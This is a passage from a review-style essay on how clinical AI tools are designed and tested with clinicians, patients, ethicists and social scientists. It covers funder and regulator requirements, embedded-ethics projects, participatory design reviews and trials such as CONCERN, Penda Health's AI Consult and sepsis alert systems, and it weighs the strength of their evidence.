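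By November 2024, the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from its organisers to the US National Science Foundation, published by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. The letter reports that bias came up as a risk in 80% of projects, misuse in 61%, and user error in only 23%. If clinical projects follow the same pattern, the review may be better at prompting questions about data than about what staff will do with an alert.

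The letter does include an example of the second kind. Researchers planning a decision aid for clinicians know that doctors might rely on it too much, so they adopt the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" doctors' judgement. While the team can still change the design, the panel might ask how it would put that principle into practice, and what would happen to patients with complicated illnesses who need more of a doctor's attention.

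The letter does not report how many projects changed, and the review's web page still cites only the first-year evaluation. There seems to be no later one. Stanford has still kept the requirement, and in its *2026 Seed Grants* call, Stanford HAI asks applicants for a one-page statement.

### Mixed teams and patient involvement

Other funders could copy Stanford fairly easily. Stanford HAI's *Computer Scientists Can’t Treat Social and Ethical Impacts as an Afterthought* (2022) reports that a committee of the US National Academies recommended that year that public funders require all computing proposals to address social and ethical risks. The National Science Foundation already asks applicants how their work might benefit society, and Stanford's organisers suggested that it ask about harm too. That question alone would only add another statement, whereas at Stanford a panel reads the statement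 and can delay funding.

A funder can also decide who must be on the team. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics* requires at least one leader from the humanities or social sciences and one from a technical field. This changes a project before it starts, which a checklist can't do. But an applicant can name a sociologist on the form without giving them any say over the design.

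Health research funders more often require researchers to involve patients. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research expects applicants to explain how patients and the public will help plan and carry out a study, and the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute in the United States has similar expectations. Patients know their own illness and care but not necessarily how a ward works, so they cannot replace social scientists. But they might have told the designers of the migraine program about the fear of brain tumours.

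Crocker and colleagues pooled earlier studies in a 2018 review for the BMJ and found that patient involvement raised the odds of people enrolling in a clinical trial by about 16%. The plausible range was 1% to 34%, so the effect may be very small. The review covered clinical trials in general, not AI, and it measured the effect of involving patients rather than the effect of funders requiring it. A team that involves patients only to satisfy a funder may well benefit less.

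### Regulators and accreditors

Regulators have more power than conferences or funders because a company that fails to satisfy them cannot sell its product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has probably influenced how some companies test clinical AI. To win authorisation for IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, its maker ran a trial in ten primary care practices, where the people taking the photographs had no experience of eye imaging. The trial was much closer to ordinary use than a test on stored, readable images. The company might have chosen this design anyway, but it needed evidence that the system worked without a specialist.

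The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices takes a similar approach more widely. It recommends that companies describe where the device fits into the clinical workflow, how much it automates and what its users have to do, and plan how to monitor its performance after sale. Such guidance is not binding. In September 2025 the agency was still working out how to measure performance in real use, and asked the public for ideas.

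The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on human oversight. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. Makers must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and they must monitor it once it is in use. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If taken seriously, this last duty would affect staffing, because a hospital could not assign oversight to a doctor who had no time to check the results.

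These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. The amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay them until August 2028 at the latest. Some companies may already be preparing, but the duties did not yet apply in late 2026, so it is too early to look for an effect on patients or staff.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has concentrated on monitoring devices after they are sold. Since June 2025, manufacturers of medical devices, including software, have had to actively collect information on how their products perform in use and report serious incidents faster. The rules are not specific to AI, and a company could comply by tracking errors without learning that nurses were too busy to act on correct alerts. The agency also runs AI Airlock, a scheme in which it works with a few companies to find out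 what evidence their products need. This could directly affect how studies are designed, but only for the companies taking part.

Device regulators deal mainly with manufacturers, which leaves many decisions to the hospital. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, addressed these decisions in guidance published in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The two organizations ask hospitals to put named people in charge of AI, check a tool's performance locally before using it, keep monitoring it afterwards, train staff and report safety problems. Much of this resembles what the Sepsis Watch team did at Duke.

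The guidance is voluntary, however, and a hospital could meet much of it by writing a policy. Accreditors could make that harder by asking for evidence of the work itself, such as the results of a silent trial on the hospital's own patients, or a record of a tool the hospital changed or switched off because staff complained.

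## Does working across disciplines change what is built and tested?

When Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research funded AI projects on people with several long-term conditions, it required every project to be multidisciplinary. For *We'll have to see how it works*, Henkin, Remfry and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 members of three of the resulting consortia. Each consortium employed 20 to 30 researchers, who used health records to group similar patients and predict future health problems.

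The interviewees were six data scientists, three clinicians, an epidemiologist, a statistician and two coordinators of patient and public involvement. The interviews took place between January and March 2023, in the projects' first full year, when many of the researchers had only just gained access to the data. The study can therefore show how mixed teams begin, but it was done too early to show what they eventually build.

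### Why joint work is slow

Many of the researchers had never worked on an AI project. They often hoped for things no model could do, and data scientists had to lower these expectations before the project could move forward. One clinical fellow, who knew little about AI at the start, later explained it to other health professionals and to patients. Clinicians are probably more familiar with AI now than in early 2023, so this obstacle may have shrunk.

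The disciplines also had different ideas of a finished result. A data scientist might try 15 slightly different ways of grouping patients and present them all. One consortium's AI coordinator was happy with this at meetings of computer scientists but cringed when clinicians were present, because they wanted to know which version to use. The statistician was used to fixing the analysis in advance and reporting one set of results. The epidemiologist saw no point in a complicated model that gave the same results as a simple one, and complained that the results lacked the measures of uncertainty medical researchers expect. That complaint may have influenced the technical work, because the epidemiologist thought colleagues had begun to develop such a measure for their AI methods.

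Practical limits on secure computing can determine what kind of model a team builds, whatever the clinicians and patients would prefer. Health records often stay inside a "safe haven", a protected system that researchers log in to remotely and cannot copy data out of. One national safe haven offered only one programming language and had bought two graphics processors, the chips that deep learning relies on, for all its users. The AI coordinator's team could have used four by itself, but had to share the two with about 50 other projects.

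Restrictions on access to patient records also slow down discussion. Colleagues without permission to see the records had to discuss slides, summaries or invented patients instead. After a suggestion at one meeting, a data scientist might have to rerun a model and bring the answer to the next.

Patients' views often reached the data scientists through the coordinators, who explained technical results in plain language and passed back the patients' questions. In one consortium, patients wanted to know about quality of life, which the records did not directly measure, so a researcher had to consider what other data could stand in for it. Henkin and colleagues did not interview any patients, so it is unclear whether the patients felt heard. They did not interview any social scientists either, although a typical group within a consortium included some.

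Data scientists credited clinicians with useful corrections, such as pointing out that a situation in an abstract model never occurs in real life. But the study did not track whether any of these suggestions changed the software. It covers communication in more detail. Data scientists moved their results from code into spreadsheets and slides, and left out technical detail for some audiences. This makes it easier for clinicians to comment, but may also remove details they would have questioned.

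### How clinicians corrected a diagnostic tool

Winter and Carusi (2022), in *(De)troubling transparency*, looked more closely at how advice entered the software. The tool was meant to search hospital records for people who might have idiopathic pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and dangerous form of high blood pressure in the lungs. Earlier diagnosis is needed, since 48% of people with pulmonary hypertension in a British patient survey had waited more than a year for a diagnosis after their first symptoms. A bioinformatics company developed the tool with a specialist centre in the National Health Service. Winter and Carusi interviewed a data scientist, a clinician and a biomedical scientist in 2019, and found three kinds of collaboration.

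The clinicians began by checking the data. Hospitals use diagnostic codes in different ways, so a code for the disease in national records does not prove that a patient has it. One clinician compared the codes in those records with information on the centre's own patients, whose diagnoses specialists had agreed on at meetings. These diagnoses became the correct answers that the model learned from.

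The clinicians also influenced the choice of variables. The data scientist had picked XGBoost, a popular program that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Company staff asked the clinician which facts pointed towards or away from the disease and which other illnesses resembled it, but did not explain why they were asking. The clinician took this as an attempt to gather expert knowledge without letting doctors' assumptions dominate the model.

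The data scientist told the hospital team that an early version of the model had produced results too good to trust, and asked them to look through its output, but withheld the accuracy figure so as not to raise their hopes. The clinician explained that patients often receive the code for the disease shortly before they are referred to the centre, so a model that uses this code will identify them, but too late to be useful.

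The team therefore had to decide when each patient's history should start and end. Doctors would learn nothing new from records made the day before a diagnosis, because they would probably already suspect the disease. Records from many years earlier might make the task unrealistically hard.

Epic's first sepsis model had a similar fault because it learned from signs that clinicians had already recognised sepsis. In the lung project, the data scientist noticed the problem from the numbers, but could not find the cause without someone who knew when patients receive a code. External validation might have missed it, because records from another hospital could contain the same code. The clinicians' advice affected the labels, the variables and the period of history the model used, which are central to what a model learns.

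The evidence still comes from only three people describing their own joint work. The data scientist praised the clinical expert's involvement as "priceless", but Winter and Carusi did not compare the tool with a version built without clinicians. They focused mainly on trust, and argue that clinicians who help to build a tool find its results easier to interpret. Doctors at other hospitals would receive the tool without having helped to build it.

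All these changes came from clinicians, while Winter and Carusi, who work in sociology and the study of science, observed the project. Their study suggests that a social scientist might have drawn more attention to social biases. When the team discussed "bias", it usually meant errors in how doctors diagnose the disease, and rarely differences by sex, race or income. If poorer patients are less likely to reach a specialist centre, a model trained on the centre's patients could miss poorer patients elsewhere. Winter and Carusi mention a case for checking such biases but do not pursue it.

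### An ethicist on the development team

One way to make sure a team considers such questions is to give someone responsibility for them. In *Embedded ethics* (2022), McLennan, Fiske and colleagues proposed that ethicists should work with the developers of medical AI throughout a project and deal with problems as they come up. The idea has precedents, including the research on ethical and social questions that accompanied the Human Genome Project. "Embedded ethics" can also mean ethics lessons for engineers, as *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) points out.

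The Technical University of Munich began trying the approach in 2019 and later added social science to it. An ethicist or social scientist attends the team's meetings, works in the same place where possible, and reports findings back while the developers can still use them. Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, describe nine methods from seven projects:

- analysis of who has a stake in the project
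- literature reviews
- ethnography
- interviews with colleagues on the project
- focus groups
- interviews with affected groups and outside experts
- bias analysis, which looks for people and factors missing from the data
- workshops
- joint publications

The projects differed greatly in what the embedded researchers did and what came of it.

| Project | What the embedded researchers did | Result that Willem and colleagues describe |
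|---|---|---|
| METHAD, an algorithm that advises on ethical dilemmas in medicine | Looked for important factors missing from the algorithm | Estimates of quality of life after treatment, not just length of life |
| DR-AI, diagnosis in dermatology and radiology | Held workshops on the uses and limits of models and data | A limitations section and a fact sheet about the model in a published paper |
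| MedAIcine, AI in medical imaging | Tested chest X-ray models on combinations of sex, age and race | Evidence that the models put older women at a particular disadvantage |
| Geriatronics, robots to assist older people | Interviewed engineers, and held focus groups and workshops with nursing students and professionals | New ideas for using the robots, agreed principles, and requirements for a data recorder |
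| NEUROTECH, brain implants and related technology | Observed relations between researchers and patients | An argument for planning what happens to implants when a trial ends |
| BIOMAP, biological markers of skin disease | Reviewed the literature and interviewed experts | Findings to inform policy recommendations |
| INTERVENE, genetic risk scores | Advised the consortium on ethical issues | No specific change |

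METHAD is the clearest example of a change in what the software takes into account, but it is an unusual project because its subject was medical ethics and one of its four team members was an ethicist. The DR-AI workshops changed what other computer scientists could learn about the model, which might prevent its misuse, but Willem and colleagues do not report a change in the model itself.

In MedAIcine, working across disciplines changed the testing. The gap in the models' performance between men and women was larger among older patients than among younger ones. A test that compared all men with all women would have understated the problem for older women. Someone had to ask about combinations of characteristics to find this, but a data scientist can now run the same test on other models.

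In the robot project, nursing students suggested arrangements that the researchers had not considered. Willem and colleagues say that the principles agreed at a workshop helped redirect the work, but they do not name any existing robot feature that engineers changed as a result.

These examples probably show embedded ethics at its best, because the people who developed the approach chose them. Willem and colleagues do not say how many suggestions the developers turned down. They recommend at least one full-time post for the whole of each project, which a small team may not be able to afford. They also found that technical colleagues sometimes wanted the embedded researcher to act as an ethics board and judge whether their research was acceptable. That would leave less time for studying the technology's effects.

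In *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), a focus group study, participants suggested including bioethicists on research teams. In *Implications for Care Relationships in Technology-Supported Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026), ethicists studied the views of patients and physical therapists while engineers were still working on an early prototype of PhysioMio, a wearable device for people recovering from a stroke.

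*Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (2025) warns that an ethicist absorbed in a project's daily decisions may neglect more fundamental questions, such as the growing influence of large technology companies on health care. The paper comes from 4D PICTURE, a project with its own embedded ethicists. The migraine project had a similar problem, in that fieldwork improved the explanations but left the doctor's authority unquestioned.

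### How often do developers involve users?

Individual projects cannot show how common any of this is. The newest review of the subject, *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026), covers studies published between 2012 and February 2026 in which clinical staff took part in developing, piloting, introducing or evaluating an AI tool that supports medical decisions. Of the 4,318 records screened, 37 qualified.

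Many of the other records had nothing to do with developing such a tool, so the review does not show that fewer than 1% of developers involve users. It also cannot show how many projects did without clinical staff, because it included only studies that involved them. *From bedside to bench* (2026) argues that most research on clinical prediction models still gives too little attention to the people who will use or influence the tools. Its example is CanRisk, which predicts the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. After its release, family doctors reported that filling in the online form took longer than a typical appointment.

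The review by Rambach and colleagues gives more detail about what involvement consists of. Only eight of the 37 studies explicitly described their work as co-design, co-creation or participatory design. In several others, users mainly gave interviews or tried out a prototype. Physicians took part in nearly all the studies and nurses in many, but therapists only occasionally. Most teams involved staff at particular points, usually during design or evaluation, rather than throughout the project.

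Users influenced the tool's interface much more than its model. In 21 studies, they helped develop the displays or explanations that accompanied the tool's output. In six, they helped identify the variables for training the model. Developers mostly chose the model and algorithm themselves.

Rambach and colleagues see this as an unequal distribution of power. To some extent it is a sensible division of labour, since a nurse has little reason to care whether a program uses decision trees or a neural network. The timing is more worrying, because by the time users test a prototype, the team has usually decided what the tool should predict and whom it should help. These decisions can matter more to a patient than the choice of algorithm.

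Which users take part also matters. Nurses may notice small changes in a patient's behaviour that never reach the structured part of the record. A model trained only on structured data will miss these changes, and a team that consults only physicians may not realise that the data omit them.

The review gives no overall figure for how often involvement led to a documented change. Many papers described involvement so briefly that Rambach and colleagues struggled to connect particular activities to design decisions. None of the 37 studies provided systematic evidence from routine use.

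The review's description of the participants includes clinicians, patients, managers, designers and software developers, but no social scientists. Some of the researchers who ran the interviews and workshops may have trained in social science, but the review does not classify them by discipline. These studies therefore cannot show how often developers work with social scientists.

Developers' views are scarce in the wider literature. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Clinical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Hogg, Al-Zubaidy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 111 interview-based and other qualitative studies of people's views on introducing clinical AI. Of the 1,721 passages it analysed, 70% came from health professionals and 7.7% from developers. Developers would be the best people to ask which suggestions they used, which they rejected and why.

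### From testing models to testing their use

Collaboration can change how a team tests a tool even if the model stays the same. *When Performance is not Enough* (Roller, Budde and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts severe infections in kidney transplant patients within 90 days. Computer scientists and clinicians built it together inside a hospital, using records from about 1,500 patients. The model had an area under the curve of 0.80 on past records. The team decided to test how well physicians did the same task rather than try to raise that figure.

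Eight physicians each judged 15 cases without the model and 15 with its help.

| | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.72 |
| Physicians alone | 0.63 |
| Physicians with the model | 0.62 |

The model predicted better than the physicians but did not improve their predictions overall. The four junior doctors did better with its help (0.64, up from 0.58), while the four senior doctors did worse (0.61, down from 0.68). With so few doctors, these differences could be due to chance. Still, if the team had tested the model alone, they would have had no reason to ask whether its display suited experienced physicians. The study shows that a tool can fail to help clinicians even when clinicians helped to build it. Ethicists co-wrote the paper but did not develop the model.

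In May 2022, an international group published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early, small-scale studies in which a decision support tool is used in live clinical care. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2022), it concentrates on clinical usefulness, safety, preparation for larger trials, and human factors, meaning how people work with the tool. A total of 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups contributed to it. The checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Among other things, researchers should report:

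- who used the tool, how the team recruited them and what training they received
- where the tool fitted into the workflow, and who made the final decision
- whether the tool changed the workflow
- how often users agreed with the tool, and why they sometimes did not
- what errors occurred and what risks they posed to patients
- how easy the tool was to use, and how users improved with practice
- how patients helped to plan or carry out the study

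A team that takes the list seriously has to study the staff as well as the software. It would have to plan much of this in advance, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards why a doctor ignored a warning. The guideline does not require a social scientist, though. A psychologist or human factors specialist could collect most of the information.

In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) checked how well 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease that gradually reduces sight, followed the DECIDE-AI reporting checklist. The studies met 84.7% of the general items on average, but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. None described the users' training, changes to the workflow, human factors, or errors. One mentioned patient involvement, and none cited DECIDE-AI.

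Ten of the 19 papers came out in or before the month the guideline appeared, so they could hardly have followed it. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues scored each paper out of 28 on the AI-specific items, which allows a rough comparison over time. The ten earlier papers averaged 8.5 points and the nine later ones 8.4. The newest paper dates from June 2023, and researchers had probably designed most of the later studies before the guideline existed, so the similar averages do not show that it failed.

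The low scores may also reflect how the review chose its studies. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues treated patients' informed consent as a sign that a study was an early clinical evaluation. But a team could obtain consent to collect eye scans and then test its model without any doctor using it. Such a study would have no learning curve to report, and its main problem would be the lack of testing in use rather than incomplete reporting.

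*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026), a newer review, suggests that reporting on users is still weak. It used a different checklist, CONSORT-AI, which covers later and more rigorous studies. Nearly all the reports stated the tool's intended use in the title or abstract, but only 33.8% fully reported how people interacted with the AI, and 36.5% fully reported an analysis of its errors. The two reviews cover different kinds of study, so their percentages do not show a trend.

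### Whose contribution was it?

The best-documented changes to a model's data came from clinicians. In the lung disease project, they provided reliable diagnoses and explained the suspicious results. For the kidney model, Roller and colleagues recommend consulting several clinicians before deciding what counts as an infection, because a definition based on one blood test includes some patients without an infection and misses milder cases. A sociologist could not easily have given this advice, because it depends on medical knowledge and on knowing how a hospital records its work.

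Embedded ethicists and social scientists instead drew attention to groups for whom a model worked less well, limits that future users should know about, and factors the developers had left out, such as quality of life. Clinicians could raise these matters too, but in the 37 studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, fairness and bias seldom came up explicitly in discussions with clinical staff. Participants directly raised related concerns in only four studies. An outsider may be more likely to raise them, particularly if doing so is part of the job.

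That is a reasonable inference from a handful of projects, but no study here tests it. Embedded ethics teams include ethicists, social scientists and clinicians. In MedAIcine, philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists worked together, so it is hard to tell whose idea led to a particular test. The same problem arises with Sepsis Watch, where clinicians proposed the telephone calls and an anthropologist studied how nurses made them work. Researchers could separate the contributions by giving the same prototype to several teams, some with only clinicians and others with clinicians and an ethnographer, and comparing the changes each team makes.

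This evidence, like the interviews about social impact, is less reliable because it is self-reported. People who have spent years on a joint project have reason to say it was worthwhile. *Machine learning for precision medicine* (2026) therefore gave AI developers group design tasks instead of relying on direct questions. Money can also influence what people report. In four of the 37 studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, several authors had substantial ties to the company developing the tool.

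Publication bias probably makes collaboration look more effective than it is, because teams may be more likely to write about an ethnographer's work when it uncovered a serious flaw than when it changed nothing. Published studies could also underestimate how often developers get outside help, since a technical paper may report a model's accuracy without mentioning the nurse who corrected the data.

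Development teams could reduce both problems with fairly little effort by keeping a dated record of all suggestions, including rejected ones, noting who made each suggestion, what the developers did about it and why. Such a record would have shown whether the patients who asked about quality of life in 2023 ever influenced a model, though not whether a change helped patients.

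## Do patients do better when clinical AI is introduced this way?

Researchers have run large randomised studies of two tools that clinicians helped to design. In American hospitals, patients died less often on wards that used one of them. In Kenyan clinics, the other improved clinicians' recorded decisions, but two studies did not find that patients recovered better. Studies of sepsis alerts also report fewer deaths, but most have weaker designs. None of these studies compared development teams with and without social scientists.

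### CONCERN and the nurses' worry

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the heart rate or blood pressure shows it. They check the patient more often and write more in the record, but colleagues rarely read these extra entries. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a worrying value in red or put a coloured note at the front. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that electronic records have no equally visible signal.

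*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes a warning system developed by a team led from Columbia University. The software searches the past 12 hours of a patient's record for evidence of extra attention from nurses, such as how often they measured vital signs, whether they withheld a drug, and what they wrote in their notes. A simple statistical model turns this evidence into an hourly score, shown as a green, yellow or red circle in the list of patients. Yellow is the most useful colour, because clinicians usually know already that a patient marked red is in trouble.

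Nurses and doctors influenced the design through design sessions, focus groups and simulations. They did not want alarms that interrupted them, so the team put the circle in a list they already used. They also wanted to know the reasons for a score, which is partly why the team chose a simple model. Before the launch, staff had about half an hour of training, and each ward had "champions" to support them.

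The researchers randomised whole wards, because clinicians who moved between patients with and without scores would have blurred the comparison. The trial covered 74 hospital units and 60,893 hospital stays, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients on wards with CONCERN died in hospital, compared with 0.95% on the other wards:

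difference = 0.95% − 0.55% = 0.40 percentage points

patients per death avoided = 1 ÷ 0.004 = 250

If the two groups were the same size, there were about 170 deaths with CONCERN and 290 without it. The raw death rates imply a relative fall of 42%, but the published figure is 35.6%, presumably because the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that hospital stays were more than half a day shorter with CONCERN. Patients were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. The trial's plan had listed unexpected transfers to intensive care as a bad outcome that CONCERN should reduce. The extra transfers may be how the system saved lives, since earlier transfer can mean earlier treatment, but they also take up scarce beds.

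This trial is the strongest evidence that a tool built around clinical work can help patients. Researchers who did not develop the system still need to repeat the trial elsewhere. The team designed it to detect a fall in deaths of about a quarter and found a larger fall, but large effects in a first trial often shrink in later ones. The main result also includes only deaths in hospital, so it would miss any patients who died soon after going home.

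The trial compared wards that got the CONCERN score, the training and the champions with wards that got usual care. Nobody tested the same model with an interrupting alarm, or without the champions, so the trial cannot show how much the careful introduction contributed.

### Penda Health's first study

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinicians' notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

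*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda changed the tool to suit how clinicians work. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically. In early tests, it checked the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The final version checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on from it.

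In early 2025 Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, graded the records of 5,666 visits.

During the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious warnings unresolved almost as often as those without it, for whom the software ran in the background without showing its warnings. Penda's staff watched clinicians in every clinic and found that the advice arrived too slowly, so engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. In March, Penda also began "active deployment", in which respected colleagues coached the clinicians and managers told each one how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the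 others.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool in the first month | Reduction after active deployment began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues treat the difference between the two periods as evidence for active deployment. The study randomised which clinicians had the tool, but it did not randomise which of them received active deployment. An outbreak of flu in March would have affected both groups, so it could not easily explain why the gap between them widened. The faster software, revised instructions to the model or an extra month of practice could explain it, because only the group with the tool had these. A fairer test of coaching would randomly give some clinicians the tool alone and others the tool with coaching.

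The error ratings are also open to some doubt. The doctors graded written records, and they may have rated the same care more highly when the note was fuller. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Two doctors grading the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance would predict. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

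Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and about 60% did not answer. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' behaviour after a visit can also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Of the patients given an unsuitable medicine, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only suitable ones, perhaps because the first group had got the medicine they wanted.

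### The 2026 trial

A second trial with more thorough follow-up began in the same network four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Kenyan family doctors who did not know which group a patient was in then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because symptoms persisted or the clinician had missed a diagnosis.

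Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could not tell from this that the raw number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

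The tool again improved the records. The odds that reviewers found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, while the model cost 4 cents, excluding the other costs of running the system.

Better decisions may have made little visible difference because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. Clinicians also followed little of the advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, but that would not help much if clinicians still disregarded it.

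The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may be a better guide to ordinary use than the coached phase of the first study. It may also have underestimated the benefit. In the first study, clinicians with the tool gradually made fewer of the mistakes that triggered red alerts, even before they saw a warning. If some of them later joined the trial's control group, what they had learned would have improved that group's results.

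Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures. One of the researchers told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a smaller but worthwhile difference. Recruiting them would take more than three years at the pace of the 2026 trial.

### The earlier sepsis studies

One of the best-known earlier results comes from TREWS, a sepsis alert system from Johns Hopkins University. In 2022 Adams and colleagues reported on its use at five hospitals, focusing on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when none did.

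All these patients were in hospitals with TREWS, so the study compared fast and slow responses to the same tool. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, notes that patients were not randomly assigned to get a fast response. A doctor may confirm an alert sooner on a quiet ward, where patients also get better care in other ways. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that several of the researchers disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health.

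In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) calls this study a trial and contrasts TREWS with Epic's first sepsis model. Mirugwe suggests that designing TREWS with clinicians was a major reason for its better results, but acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their data, their definition of the target and the support they had from hospitals. Nobody has tested a version of TREWS designed without clinicians, so the TREWS results cannot show what their involvement added.

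COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, alerts nurses in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,217 patients from before and after its launch. The in-hospital death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%, according to Physician's Weekly. The share of patients who received the full bundle of recommended sepsis care rose by five percentage points.

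No survival results for Sepsis Watch seem to have been published. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says that Duke has doubled its compliance with the three-hour part of the federal sepsis measure since the launch. Before the launch, emergency staff completed three of the main items on time for 51% of patients. Doubling that would give more than 100%, so the claim must refer to a different or stricter measure. Better compliance may not save lives. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reports research that questions whether the care that the measure requires reduces deaths. The registered study of Sepsis Watch, listed in Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, had 32,003 patients and no control group. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the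 model predicts sepsis at another health system.

Two randomised trials of warning systems had less impressive results than the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group. An older trial by Bailey and colleagues, summarised in *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, included 19,116 patients at an American hospital. Its alerts were good at identifying patients who would need intensive care or die, but sending the alerts to the nurse manager did not change the number of patients who needed intensive care or died. CONCERN had a better result, perhaps partly because it showed its score to nurses and doctors on the ward, but the two systems differed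 in many other ways.

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out

When a hospital's death rate falls after it introduces a tool, something else might be the cause. The rate might already have been falling, the hospital might have hired more nurses that month, or the patients might have been different. The COMPOSER study ran from January 2021 to April 2023, when waves of Covid-19 repeatedly changed who was in hospital. Statistical adjustment can account for a steady trend or a measured difference between patients, but not for a sudden change that nobody recorded.

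The tool can also change which patients a hospital counts. In an invented example, a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 1,000 patients a year and 110 of them die, a death rate of 11%. An alert then leads staff to diagnose another 200 mild cases, two of whom die, as they would have done anyway:

new death rate = (110 + 2) ÷ (1,000 + 200) ≈ 9.3%

The rate has fallen by 1.7 percentage points, but no lives have been saved. Researchers can avoid this mistake by using a definition of sepsis that does not depend on staff suspecting it, or by counting deaths among all patients.

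Preparing for a tool can have its own effects. Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for situated AI-human decision making*, evaluated software that helps British general practices decide how urgently to see patients. To prepare for it, practices replaced eight urgency labels, such as "24-hour", with three: urgent, soon and routine. Each old label had a new equivalent, so the proportions of cases at each level of urgency should have stayed about the same, but they shifted significantly before any algorithm had made a suggestion. A before-and-after study could easily have attributed the effect of the new labels to the AI.

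Hospitals that want to give everyone a tool can still make a fairer comparison by introducing it in stages, in random order, a design called a stepped wedge. During the rollout, some wards have the tool and others do not, so a hospital-wide change affects both groups. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, planned such a study because most earlier studies had only compared results before and after a system was introduced.

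### What the studies varied

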